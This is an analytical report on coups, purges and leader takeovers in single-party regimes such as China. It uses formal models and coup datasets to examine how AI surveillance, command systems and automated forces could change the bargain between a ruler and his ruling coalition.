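# Seizures of power inside single-party autocracies that use advanced AI

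## How power is held and seized in a single-party regime

In a single-party autocracy, one party monopolizes office and controls the army, the police and the courts. China, Vietnam, North Korea, Laos and Cuba have such regimes today, and the Soviet Union had one for most of its history. Voters in these countries cannot remove the leader, but his colleagues sometimes can. He can also remove them, usually much more easily. Advanced AI matters to this contest because both sides rely on informers, personnel files, guards, telephone lines and troops, and governments are shifting parts of that work to software. Nobody has documented a palace coup that depended on AI, so any judgement about one must rest on indirect evidence.

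A leader's ruling coalition is the group of people whose cooperation he needs to stay in power. In a single-party regime, they are the few dozen officials who run the party apparatus, the armed forces, the security services and the larger provinces. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of economists' work on dictatorship, separates external threats to a ruler, above all revolution, from internal ones, such as a coup by his subordinates. Internal threats have been more dangerous. The survey cites a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The count covers all kinds of dictatorship, including military ones, so it does not give the odds facing a Chinese general secretary. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik describes a bargain between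 the leader and his allies that rests on mutual threat. The leader can use his position to take more power at his allies' expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup.

### Coups, purges and takeovers

Five terms cover most of what can happen between a leader and his coalition.

- A palace coup is the removal of the leader by members of his own ruling coalition, by force or under the threat of it. The party stays in power.
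- A leader's takeover is the reverse seizure, in which the leader strips his coalition of the power to check or remove him.
- A purge is the removal of members of the elite from office by expulsion, arrest or death. Leaders purge rivals, and so do factions that have just won.
- Factional capture means that one group within the elite gains control of an instrument meant to serve the whole party, such as the police, the guards or an AI system. Nobody has to fall from office for this to happen, and the leader may not notice it.
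- A succession struggle is a contest over who follows a leader who has died, is failing or is due to step down. Any of the other four can occur in the course of one.

The line between a coup and a legal removal can be hard to draw. Suppose a committee votes its leader out while troops wait nearby. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which presents one of the standard coup datasets, counts only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. The attempt need not be violent, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for seven days. A vote by a body entitled to hold it is legal, so the committee's vote is probably not a coup by this standard. Powell and Thyne also exclude the Syrian premier who came to office in 1962 through a vote of confidence and then dissolved parliament, and the Thai general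 who bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008.

Under the definition above, the removal is a palace coup if the members would have voted differently, or the leader would have refused to go, had the soldiers stayed in barracks. This is harder to establish than illegality because it depends on what frightened people would have done in other circumstances. That difficulty is also a reason to suspect that coup datasets miss some of the most important seizures of power in single-party regimes.

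If a leader arrests his deputy, it is a purge rather than a palace coup, because the leader keeps his post. Powell and Thyne excluded 46 events found in earlier datasets because no one had challenged the chief executive's position. In one of these, in South Vietnam in December 1964, military leaders purged much of the government and arrested politicians but left the president in office.

The arrest may also be part of a leader's takeover, depending on what the deputy could have done. If he was one of the few people able to move troops or rally a meeting against the leader, and nobody of equal influence replaces him, the coalition has lost some of its power to refuse the leader. Researchers define takeovers differently. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) covers 495 cases by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019, in both democracies and autocracies. Goldsmith (2024) counts only self-coups,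 which are rapid and illegal, and verifies 147 between 1950 and 2022. The periods differ, but part of the gap is presumably due to gradual takeovers, which Goldsmith excludes. A takeover carried out through expulsions under party rules will tend to be gradual.

Whether the deputy was really plotting is a separate question, and it is hard for outsiders to tell a real plot from one the leader invented. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours from their coup data, partly because governments have an incentive to invent them as a pretext for repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* registry, by contrast, includes 281 conspiracies among its 1,161 coup events since 1945.

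### The party-state, with China as the model

The Communist Party of China has about 100 million members. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) lists 205 members in the Central Committee, 23 in the Political Bureau (Politburo) and seven in the Politburo's Standing Committee, as of March 2026. By the end of October the Politburo was down to 22 members, according to The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens*. Party officials outrank their government counterparts at every level, so a provincial party secretary is senior to the governor.

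On paper, the Chinese Communist Party's top leaders are elected from below. Under the party constitution (English text in China Daily, 2023), a National Congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, the Standing Committee and the general secretary, who must already sit on the Standing Committee. It also decides who joins the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the armed forces.

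In practice, the top leaders do much to choose the people who elect them. The outgoing Central Committee sets the number of congress delegates and the procedure for electing them. The Politburo convenes the Central Committee. The Organization Department, the party's personnel agency, assigns officials across the party and state, and many of the electors therefore owe their jobs to a system that the winners control. Xi Jinping himself chaired the meeting on 23 October 2022 at which the new Central Committee gave him a third term as general secretary, according to China Daily's *Communique of the first plenary session of the 20th CPC Central Committee* (2022).

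The party constitution has no separate procedure for dismissing the general secretary. The Central Committee can remove one of its members from his party post, or expel him, by a two-thirds vote in full session. Between sessions, the Politburo can act first and seek confirmation later. These rules presumably apply to the general secretary, since he is also a Central Committee member. But he is responsible for convening the Politburo and its Standing Committee, so colleagues who want him out must either meet without his summons or turn against him at a meeting he has called.

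Xi's opponents put themselves in danger even by counting votes beforehand, because the party constitution obliges every member to "firmly oppose all factional and clique activities" and to uphold Xi's core position. They could cite another clause, which forbids any leader to make decisions arbitrarily or place himself above his party organization. Because both sides can quote the same document, the outcome may well depend on who controls the building, the guards and the telephones.

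The rules work far better when superiors use them against subordinates. The party's internal investigation service, known as discipline inspection, can detain and expel officials before any court acts. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection heads the service, and since 2018 a state body, the National Supervisory Commission, has worked jointly with the party's inspectors (Lawrence 2021, *China's Political System in Charts*). An inspection commission that suspects a member of the standing committee at its own level has to take the case to the commission one level up. The central commission has no commission above it, so the constitution offers inspectors no obvious route to a case against the general secretary. He can use the inspectors himself, however, and Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* describes the central commission as an exceptionally effective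 instrument of Xi's against his rivals.

The fall of Zhang Youxia, Xi's senior deputy on the Central Military Commission, shows the usual order of events. According to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), investigators opened the case around 24 January 2026, the national legislature's standing committee removed him from the state military commission at the end of August, and the Central Committee confirmed his expulsion from the party in late October, nine months after the investigation began.

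For anyone planning a seizure, in either direction, the useful map is of weapons, files and communications.

| Body | Who fills it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission | Central Committee; the party leader chairs it | Weapons: the People's Liberation Army, the People's Armed Police and the militia |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security, under the party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Party leadership, with formal appointment of ministers by the legislature | Police, intelligence and much of the country's surveillance data |
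| Central Commission for Discipline Inspection | National Congress; its choice of secretary needs Central Committee approval | Files: complaints, investigations and detentions of party members |
| Organization Department | Party leadership | Files: careers, assessments and appointments |
| General Office of the Central Committee | Party leadership; a Standing Committee member now heads it | Communications: the leaders' documents, schedules and secure lines, and the guards around them |
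| Publicity Department | Party leadership | Communications: the press, broadcasting and the official version of events |

China's armed forces formally serve the party, not the country. The party's Central Military Commission (CMC) has a state counterpart with the same name and nearly the same members, and Xi chairs both. The constitution gives the CMC chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. The party has expanded this provision into the chairman responsibility system, which gives him the final decision on all major military matters. Each military unit has a political commissar, a party officer who shares command and is responsible for the unit's loyalty. The leader protection unit, an armed body that guards the top leaders and controls access to them, is small compared with an army but is already close to the leaders.

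Below the leader, no single official commands everything in the table. For example, one official commands tanks and another holds the investigators' files on who is wavering. This separation is a form of coup-proofing, an arrangement that makes a coup harder to organize or less likely to succeed. It forces plotters to recruit across organizations, where each approach risks betrayal. The separation has recently weakened in one place. According to The Rio Times, by early November 2026 only two of the CMC's seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by Zhang Shengmin, a general who used to run the commission's own discipline body.

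Other single-party regimes divide power differently from China. In the Soviet Union the army answered to a defence ministry and had party political officers inside it, while for long periods the secret police controlled troops, files, the leaders' bodyguards and the government telephone network. That made the secret police chief far more dangerous than any one Chinese security minister. Vietnam has usually spread the top posts among four people (general secretary, state president, prime minister and chair of the National Assembly), which gives a leader more colleagues of nearly his own rank. Police officials can still compete for power there. To Lam, who became general secretary in 2024, had run the public security ministry for eight years. The Kim family has led North Korea for three generations. Closeness to the leader counts for more there than any committee seat, and several guard and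 security services watch one another on his behalf.

### Three grades of AI

The easiest mistake to make in arguments about AI and coups is to shift from one kind of system to another, and at least three kinds are relevant.

Monitoring and data analysis software already in use compares bank records, property registers, travel, phone data and camera footage, and flags people or transactions for an official to investigate. It changes who has information about whom and how soon they get it. Someone still has to read the alert, decide to open a case and send people to detain the target, and any of them can warn the target or suppress the file.

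AI systems that support command and planning reach further into the army. They combine reports from sensors and units, propose courses of action, draft orders and track who has carried them out. The Chinese military calls forces whose sensing, planning and weapons depend on AI "intelligentized". Officers still give the orders and soldiers still carry them out, but officers now learn about events through software that other people maintain. This could decide a coup, because uncommitted commanders tend to wait until they can see who is winning. Anyone able to delay a message, or to make a garrison appear to have joined one side, could sway these commanders without winning over any soldiers.

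The remaining grade is machines that could seize a ministry or fire on a crowd after soldiers had refused to. As far as outsiders can tell, no state has these at scale. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, since the pilot can refuse. But such drones do shift the power to refuse from a battalion of infantry to a smaller group of operators, armourers and network administrators. A regime could therefore get much closer to a force that needs nobody's agreement before anyone announced an autonomous army.

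Evidence about one grade carries over poorly to the others. When a database exposes a corrupt vice-governor, that is evidence of how hard it has become to hide money, and perhaps a plot, but not that a leader could do without his generals. Likewise, an official whose phone records inspectors already hold can be in danger even if the regime has no robot divisions.

AI could strengthen either whoever holds the top post or whoever operates the AI systems. Under the party's rules these should be the same person, since the systems belong to bodies that answer to the leader. In practice, lower officials run the data centre, keep the administrator passwords and decide when to retrain a model, and those officials have superiors, careers and perhaps patrons to consider. If control of the systems comes with the top post, a faction that seizes the post also gains the systems. But if control depends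 on access, a deputy minister with the right credentials may matter more during a seizure of power than most of the Politburo.

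## Formal models: the bargain between ruler and allies when machines replace them

A ruler depends on other people to carry out his orders, which limits what he can do to them. A general who expects a purge can stop obeying, and a security chief can refuse to arrest a colleague. Egorov and Sonin cite historians of Stalin's last decade who concluded that even he could not act without first building a temporary coalition. If software and machines take over part of the work of generals and policemen, this limit should weaken. Formal models, which reduce a political contest to a few players with stated aims, choices and information, make it easier to work out how much it would weaken and who would benefit. These models leave a great deal out, and Egorov and Sonin themselves warn against mistaking a two-player game for a description of an actual dictatorship.

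### How allies hold a ruler to the bargain

No court in a single-party regime will enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies, so in Svolik's 2009 model the allies have to enforce it by threatening a coup. The ruler can take more than his agreed share of power in small ways, for example by putting a client in charge of a garrison. His allies would stop him if they were sure what he was doing, but they see only part of it. Because they could lose everything if a coup failed, they tend to hold back when the signs are ambiguous.

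A ruler who gets away with one such move is harder to remove, which makes his next move safer. Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, from established ones, where he has gathered so much power that they no longer can. Two rulers who start in the same position may end up in different kinds of regime because only one ruler's allies noticed early. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, trace the ruler's success to the combination of his supporters' imperfect information about his actions and his inability to commit to respecting their share.

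AI could worsen the information problem. Few Politburo members could judge what a new data system does or why an engineer has rerouted a command link, so technical changes are a good way to take power unobserved. The same tools could help the allies if they all received a record of every order, but a leader has little reason to offer this.

A ruler sometimes has a reason to give his allies a way to punish him. Gehlbach and colleagues work through a simplified version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a leader faces two challenges in succession and needs the help of two notables. He survives for certain if both help, survives with probability λ if only one does, and falls if neither does. He promises each of them a wage but can break the promise. If each notable sees only his own wage, the leader can cheat one and rely on the other. But if a council lets each see what the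 other received, both can desert a leader who cheats either of them. He therefore pays both, and both help him, which makes him safer than he would be without the council.

Myerson was not writing about AI, but it fits naturally into his model through λ, which measures how well the ruler manages with half his supporters gone. A ruler with a low λ keeps his promises even without a council, because he needs every supporter. In a middle range, he needs the council to make his promises believable. Above that range, both notables will help at the second challenge however the leader has behaved, so neither can threaten to desert. Machines that stand in for missing allies raise λ. Depending on where a ruler starts, they could make him want a stronger Politburo or stop him needing one. But notables who expect no wage from a very strong ruler have reason to refuse him at the first challenge, because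 in this model the reward for surviving is less than the cost of helping him twice.

A ruling party can serve as the council. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, argues that a power-sharing deal is credible when the party really controls access to political posts and people expect it to last. A leader could use AI to weaken such a deal without breaking any party rules. He could respect every appointment while moving the decisions that used to belong to those posts into an AI system run from his own office.

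It is also not enough for the allies to see a breach. In his 2012 book, Svolik cited China as a dictatorship with regular, institutionalized leadership changes. Xi's third term later broke that pattern, and everyone entitled to object could see it.

Allies therefore want not only information but also a means of defending their share, such as troops, a province or a veto. Jack Paine, a political scientist at Emory University, studies how sharing real power with a rival also makes the rival more dangerous to the ruler. A ruler's promise is worth little to an ally who cannot punish the ruler for breaking it, but the means to do so could also be used for a coup. Giving an official day-to-day control of AI-equipped forces would share power in this way, even if the leader considered it a technical appointment.

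### What loyalty costs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), models how much a ruler must give his allies to keep their support. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone who might become one of the ruler's essential supporters. From this group the ruler draws his ruling coalition, which the theory calls the winning coalition and which has size W. A challenger can promise the coalition's members more than they get now, but they cannot be sure that he will keep them in the coalition once he has won, because he might prefer other people from the selectorate.

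Suppose the government has revenue R = 100 and the ruler needs W = 10 supporters from a pool of S = 100 people. A challenger can promise each supporter at most 10. In the version that Gehlbach and colleagues present, a defector has a W/S chance, here one in ten, of a place in the challenger's final coalition, so the promise is worth only 1 to him. The ruler can match that by paying each supporter 1, and he keeps 90. In general, he pays each supporter R/S and keeps R(1 − W/S).

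If AI lets the ruler manage with four supporters instead of ten, he keeps 96, assuming a hundred people could still replace the four. If only eight officials have the training and clearance to run the new systems, he must pay each of the four 12.5 and keeps 50. A ruler who needs few people may still have to pay them heavily if they are hard to replace. He would benefit from training far more operators than he needs, although more people would then know how the systems work.

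The theory also assumes that the ruler's allies are safe with him. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) instead considers allies who are as unsure of their places under the ruler as under a challenger. The ruler then has no advantage and must match the challenger's best offer. With the numbers above, he would have to pay ten supporters 10 each and keep nothing. Zeilberger regards both cases as extremes, since allies are never perfectly safe and always know an incumbent better than a newcomer. She contrasts Hu Jintao, who left the party largely intact, with Xi, whose anti-corruption campaign brought down many top officials.

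A ruler who can replace his allies with machines gives them a reason to doubt their future with him, so he must offer them more to keep them loyal. This works against the savings from AI. Zeilberger also concludes that members of the inner circle may have an incentive to tolerate purges, or even to destabilize their own group, because insecurity forces the ruler to offer more to those who remain.

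### Which members a coalition can lose

The models so far treat allies as recipients of payments. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin instead ask who can safely get rid of whom. In their model, each member of the ruling group has a certain amount of power. Any subgroup with more power than the others combined can expel them, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Members cannot commit to stopping after one round of expulsions.

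Gehlbach and colleagues show that two members cannot coexist, because the stronger expels the weaker. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can coexist. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger partner, so he refuses. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins them, the three use their combined power of 12 to expel him, because they are safe with one another but not with him.

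Adding a leader with a power of 20 makes a group of five. The other four members have a combined power of 22 and could remove him, but the member with 10 sees that he would be removed next. The group is therefore stable until the leader dies. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use these numbers to model Stalin's death and the fall of his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria. They chose the numbers to fit a known outcome, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

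AI could change the outcome of this example. Suppose the leader gives the weakest member's job to software, which takes away that member's 3 units of power. The other three now have 19 units against the leader's 20, so the leader can expel them all. The strongest members therefore have a reason to defend the weakest member's job, if they realize that its loss would leave them open to expulsion. In the original model, power changes hands when a strong enough group decides to expel someone, but here the leader can shift it alone by introducing a new computer system.

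Egorov and Sonin add time to the model. Holding the top post increases the leader's power by one unit each period. If three factions start with 3, 4 and 5 units of power and the strongest holds the post, its power grows to 6, then 7, and would next reach 8, more than the other two combined. The two weaker factions therefore replace the leader when his faction reaches 7. They can do this only because they know his strength and because it grows slowly. If an AI programme brought him three units at once, his faction would go from 5 to 8 in a single step, and the others would have to act before his power had visibly grown much.

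Reducing the number of allies can also unsettle those who remain. Egorov and Sonin note that a group of equals is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). If a group of seven loses one member, three of the remaining six can expel the other three as soon as their strengths differ slightly. The exact numbers mean little for a real Politburo, but the model may help explain why one removal can set off several more.

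### A worked bargain

There seems to be no published model of an autocrat's bargain with his coalition that includes AI. Egorov and Sonin's survey, dated March 2026, has sections on propaganda, repression, coalitions and succession, but none on AI. The example below is a simplified model made for this report. It borrows from the models above, and its numbers are invented.

- The regime yields rents R each year, meaning the money, posts and favours that the ruler can keep or give away.
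- Ally i would succeed in a plot with probability pᵢ. If he fails, he gets nothing.
- The prize w is what the ruler keeps after paying everyone. A successful plotter takes his place and receives it.
- The ally stays loyal if the ruler pays him at least pᵢ times w.

The ruler pays no more than he must, so he keeps R minus the sum of these payments. Solving for the prize gives w = R / (1 + the sum of the pᵢ). With R at 100, the results are as follows.

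| Allies | Sum of the probabilities | Ruler keeps | Each ordinary ally gets | Keyholder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.1 | 1.0 | 50 | 5 | – |
| Ten at 0.05 | 0.5 | 67 | 3.3 | – |
| Four at 0.1 | 0.4 | 71 | 7.1 | – |
| Four at 0.05 | 0.2 | 83 | 4.2 | – |
| Three at 0.05, one at 0.5 | 0.65 | 61 | 3 | 30 |

The first row shows the regime before AI. In the fourth, machines have replaced six of the ten allies and halved each remaining ally's chance of a successful plot, which cuts the ruler's bill from 50 to 17. The two rows between show each change separately. Halving the chances of all ten allies would bring half of that saving, and cutting their number to four without changing their chances would bring almost two-thirds. The ruler's share depends only on the sum of the allies' chances of a successful plot.

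A larger prize also makes plotting more attractive. Each of the four has half his former chance of success, but his pay drops only from 5 to 4.2 because the prize has grown from 50 to 83. The larger prize also tempts people whom the ruler does not pay. A system administrator with a one-in-a-hundred chance of seizing power would have expected to gain 0.5 by trying in the old regime and expects to gain 0.83 in the new one.

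In the last row, one of the four allies controls the AI forces and would succeed in a coup half the time. He alone must receive 30, about half as much as the ruler keeps. The ruler is still richer than he was with ten allies, and would remain so unless this ally's chance of success rose above 0.85. But the ruler now depends heavily on one man, much as rulers have always depended on their guards. He could appoint someone less capable, but the system might then be run badly. Egorov and Sonin describe this as a general problem for dictators, since competent subordinates are also better able to betray them. The ruler could also control the forces himself, if engineers can build a system that obeys only him and he doesn't need people to maintain it.

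Splitting the keys between two officials might be cheaper. If neither can act without the other, neither has much to gain by plotting alone, and the ruler can pay them far less than 30 unless they trust each other. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, two officials who seize power together cannot both be safe afterwards. The ruler can take some reassurance from this, because it gives the weaker official a reason to report the stronger.

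The example leaves out punishment, which real rulers use freely. If a failed plotter also loses 5, through prison or the ruin of his family for example, the pay that each of ten allies at 0.1 needs drops from 5 to 2.75. Fear works best on people who would probably fail, so with three weak allies and a keyholder, the weak ones need no pay to stay loyal, but the keyholder still needs almost 32.

### The danger before the machines are ready

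The table compares settled arrangements and leaves out the transition between them. The ruler has to go from ten allies to four, and the six he plans to dismiss still have their troops and offices while engineers build the machines that will replace them.

An ally who is paid 5 a year and expects the present arrangement to last ten years values loyalty at 50. A plot is also worth 50 to him if it has a one-in-ten chance of winning him 50 a year for ten years. If he learns that a machine will do his job from next year, loyalty is worth only this year's 5, while a plot is still worth 50, or more if he would inherit the machine. The ruler would have to pay him 50 at once to keep him from plotting. Paying six such allies would take 300, three times the regime's yearly rents.

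Even allies who are sure of keeping their places lose something, because their bargaining power is about to halve. They can expect 5 this year and 4.2 in each of the next nine, or about 42.5 in total. The ruler can afford to make up this loss with a bonus of 7.5 each, but he cannot buy off the allies who must go.

Once the machines work, the ruler could pay the six former allies their old 5 a year as a pension and still keep 53, more than he had before. This agreement would suit everyone, but by then the allies will have lost the power to make him pay. Gehlbach and colleagues find this problem throughout authoritarian politics: a leader promises rewards to people who make him more secure, and once he is secure, no independent authority can hold him to the promise.

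Allies who expect to lose their power therefore have reason to act against the ruler while they still can. The most dangerous time for him may come before the system works, when officials believe it will. He can shorten this period by moving fast, or hide the system's purpose by presenting it as a tool for catching smugglers. He can also purge the most dangerous allies first, though the others may take that as a warning.

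Even so, the allies may not act. Each has to persuade others that the threat is real, and an official who expects to be among the four survivors gains more by reporting the plot than by joining it. If the change is slow and its purpose unclear, the allies may wait for better evidence until it is too late. In that case, Svolik's contested dictatorship becomes an established one without anyone attempting a coup.

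### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Suppose the ruler pays each of his four allies as if he had a 0.05 chance of overthrowing him, but one has secret access to the command system and a chance of 0.5. The ruler pays that ally 4.2 for loyalty, while a plot is worth about 42 to him. He therefore plots, and the ruler has an even chance of falling. A similar error is less dangerous in the older regime. If one of the ten allies there has a chance of 0.2 instead of 0.1, he too has reason to plot, but he fails four times out of five. When the ruler cannot judge his allies' strength, having fewer of them still saves money but no longer makes him safer, because underestimating just one can bring him down.

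A nervous ruler may prefer to purge a possible keyholder rather than pay him, but purging him helps little if his successor receives the same access. Uncertainty can also protect the ruler, since an official may not know whether the system would obey him in a crisis and cannot rehearse a coup to find out.

The example also assumes that payments are credible. If the allies doubt that next year's 4.2 will arrive, they will ask for power they can use to enforce it, which brings back Paine's problem. If each of the four insists on a command that gives him a 0.25 chance of success, the probabilities again add up to 1 and the ruler keeps 50, the same as with ten allies. Without credible payments, the ruler can therefore lose everything he gained by having fewer allies. The keyholder also becomes harder to satisfy, because the ruler has a strong incentive to promise him 30 and then look for a way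 to replace him.

The leader of an ordinary coup also has trouble making believable promises, because the officers he has to recruit cannot be sure he will reward them. In selectorate theory, this doubt is the ruler's main protection. A keyholder who could take the capital from a control room would need fewer accomplices and would have to make fewer promises. This makes him more dangerous to the ruler than an equally ambitious general who needs several other commanders to join him.

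Lastly, the example leaves out the public. Allies also run provinces, settle grievances and keep soldiers willing to face a crowd, and machines may do these things badly. If cutting ten allies to four raised the risk of a successful revolution by 40 percentage points, a ruler who cared only about his expected income would gain nothing from the cut. A ruler who put survival first would refuse a much smaller increase in risk, and might keep allies who are unnecessary by the example's arithmetic. Egorov and Sonin cite research which found that popular unrest makes coups more likely, so a ruler who has cut his coalition to save money could face crowds and an ambitious keyholder at the same time.

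## Cross-national data: few military coups, many purges

The models explain why a ruler and his allies have reason to strike at each other, but not how often they do. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost it by unconstitutional means. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders deposed 205 in coups, 32 fell to popular uprisings, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, 20 were assassinated and 16 were removed by foreign powers. Egorov and Sonin date the 205 coups to 1945 to 2002, but the book gives the period as 1946 to 2008.

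Insiders therefore account for two-thirds of irregular exits, but a dictator's overall chance of falling to them is lower, because Svolik leaves out leaders who died naturally or handed over power by the rules. Communist parties have had many of both. Mao Zedong, Leonid Brezhnev and Kim Il Sung all died in office.

The American political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz count regimes instead of leaders. Paine's *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) cites a figure from their work that coups ended 35% of the authoritarian regimes that have collapsed since 1945. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of their book, reports that 45% of the 280 regimes in their data began with coups. Coups make up a smaller share of regime collapses than of leaders' exits, partly because many coups replace the leader and leave the regime in place. The 35% therefore excludes palace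 coups in single-party states, which are of this kind.

### What the coders do with a Politburo vote

Svolik's rules exclude any exit that follows an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body. Yet he lists Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the Central Committee approved, as a coup. The case can qualify because he defines a coup broadly, as the forced removal of a leader by any regime insider, with or without soldiers. But whoever classifies it must still judge whether the committee made the decision or ratified one that a few conspirators had already imposed.

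Other researchers would record the same event differently. Powell and Thyne, who count only illegal attempts, would probably leave it out. Geddes and her co-authors would find no regime change, because the Communist Party went on ruling. A conspirator caught counting votes in advance would be recorded, if at all, as the victim of a purge. If AI made removals in committee easier, a standard coup dataset might therefore show no sign of it.

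### Communist armies and the hard cases

Perlmutter and LeoGrande (1982), in *The Party in Uniform*, found no recorded case of an army revolting against party authority in a fully consolidated communist system. *The Party's Command*, a more recent conference paper, attributes the near absence of military coups in communist states to how those states organize military command.

The claim depends heavily on what "fully consolidated" means. If a regime counts as consolidated only while its army obeys, the claim is true by definition. Four cases from around 1980 test the claim.

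In Poland, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the defence minister, became prime minister in February 1981 and party leader in October. In December he imposed martial law to suppress the independent trade union Solidarity. Perlmutter and LeoGrande describe this as officers rescuing a deadlocked party, in alliance with its hardliners. The timing supports their account, since the Central Committee had made Jaruzelski party leader two months before he sent out the troops. But the party's need for a general as leader also shows that it had lost some of its control over the military.

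Communist officers in Afghanistan brought their party to power in April 1978 by overthrowing a non-communist president. Seventeen months later, after a gunfight at the palace, Prime Minister Hafizullah Amin ousted the party leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, in a palace coup and then had him killed.

Grenada is harder to dismiss. In October 1983 the majority on the ruling party's central committee put the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, under house arrest after a dispute over sharing the leadership. A crowd freed him, but soldiers recaptured and shot him. The army commander then announced a military council, which governed until American troops invaded less than a week later. Although the commander sat on the central committee and the killing grew out of a party dispute, soldiers ruled in place of the party for those few days.

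In South Yemen the leader struck first. In January 1986 the bodyguards of Ali Nasir Muhammad, who headed both state and party, shot several of his rivals as they gathered for a Politburo meeting. His attempt at a leader's takeover failed. The armed forces split, thousands of people died in under two weeks, and he fled the country.

In 1982, Perlmutter and LeoGrande excluded Afghanistan, South Yemen and Ethiopia from their theory as "Marxist-praetorian" regimes, in which the army dominated the party. Their exclusion of South Yemen therefore could not have been a response to the events of 1986. The reason they gave, that factions of the existing elite had taken power by coup, fits Afghanistan better than South Yemen, whose ruling movement had fought the British for independence.

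An army acting as an institution has almost never overthrown an established communist party, but men who command troops have repeatedly decided who leads one, as Perlmutter and LeoGrande note. They call the officer corps the "party-in-uniform" because its senior members hold party rank and are drawn into any serious split at the top. The rarity of military coups should therefore not reassure a general secretary much if the danger to him comes from a rival faction backed by some of the generals.

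### Why communist officers rarely try

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for this restraint. They predict different patterns of attempts and outcomes, so they can be compared.

If political officers inside the army explain why single-party regimes have few military coups, plots should be rare, but a plot that escapes notice should succeed about as often as anywhere else. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews 2022) tests this on dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. It finds that political officers are very good at preventing coup attempts but not especially good at stopping one under way. They are spread across units and report upwards, so they can pass on a rumour but cannot fight as a force. One example is Mozambique, whose ruling party survived a coup attempt in 1975, introduced political officers three years later and then went more than 40 years without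 another attempt.

Rival armed forces should have the opposite effect. A presidential guard or armed police force may not learn of a plot in advance, but it can fight the plotters. The political scientist Erica De Bruin compared security forces in 110 countries for *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018). She found that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, but not less frequent. Attempts also become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force, presumably because officers recognize that it is meant to counter them. Rival forces may have saved particular communist leaders, but they do not explain why communist regimes have had few recorded attempts, even counting failed ones.

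A party that built its own army in a guerrilla war should have loyal officers, at least while the founding generation lives. This explanation fits China, Vietnam and Cuba, but not East Germany or Hungary, where the army stayed obedient even though Soviet power had installed the party. Soviet garrisons are an obvious alternative reason for that obedience. If the explanation is right, China's protection against coups is also weakening each year, since no serving officer fought in the revolution.

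Perlmutter and LeoGrande favour shared careers as the explanation. If they are right, officers should take sides within the party instead of turning against it. Poland, Grenada and South Yemen all fit this prediction, but Romania in 1989 fits less well. Svolik recounts that the army there stopped using force against protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power within days.

No dataset on coups or purges contains a case in which either side had AI-equipped forces. Svolik's data end in 2008 and Matthews's in 2010, so any claim about AI has to extrapolate from human soldiers. AI monitoring most resembles the political officer. It could notice unusual meetings or movements across thousands of units, but an alert alone would not stop advancing troops. An AI-equipped guard force under separate command would resemble De Bruin's counterweights, and her finding about new counterweights suggests that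 the months after a leader announces such a force would be dangerous. The ties formed by shared careers could weaken if engineers with no history in the party or the army run the systems, because enrolling them in the party would not give them 30 years of common service.

### Coups as contests over expectations

Detection matters before a coup begins. Once it has begun, the outcome depends largely on the majority of officers, who are neither plotters nor loyalists. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that these officers mainly want to end up on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. Each therefore tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters win by making their success look certain, which is why they go to the radio station and announce victory before they have won. In Singh's data, attempts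 led by senior officers succeed most often and those led by ordinary soldiers least. Generals can create that impression through orders and meetings, without having to capture a transmitter as a sergeant would.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this account. The heads of the KGB, the army and the interior ministry moved against Mikhail Gorbachev, leader of a party that had recently given up its legal monopoly on power. They controlled far more force than their opponents, but they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and left him able to reach the public and the army. At their televised press conference, their nominal leader's hands shook. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

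*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) turns the same idea into a model that can be estimated from data. Each potential participant gains b from joining a coup that succeeds and loses k from joining one that fails. The coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each person receives his own slightly inaccurate signal of it. He joins if he thinks the chance of success is above k/(b + k).

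When the signals are nearly exact, the regime falls if θ, the share of potential participants needed to topple it, is below b/(b + k), where b is the reward for success and k is the penalty for failure. That threshold is one half if the reward equals the penalty, and one tenth if the penalty is nine times the reward. Baker and colleagues also note that coup attempts have become rarer over the decades, while their success rate has stayed fairly stable. Stronger regimes, weaker motives for rebellion, or changes in what people know could each produce that pattern.

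A leader could use AI to raise both θ and k. If machines keep working when soldiers stay home, more people must defect before he falls. Good records make it harder for a failed plotter to claim that he was only following orders.

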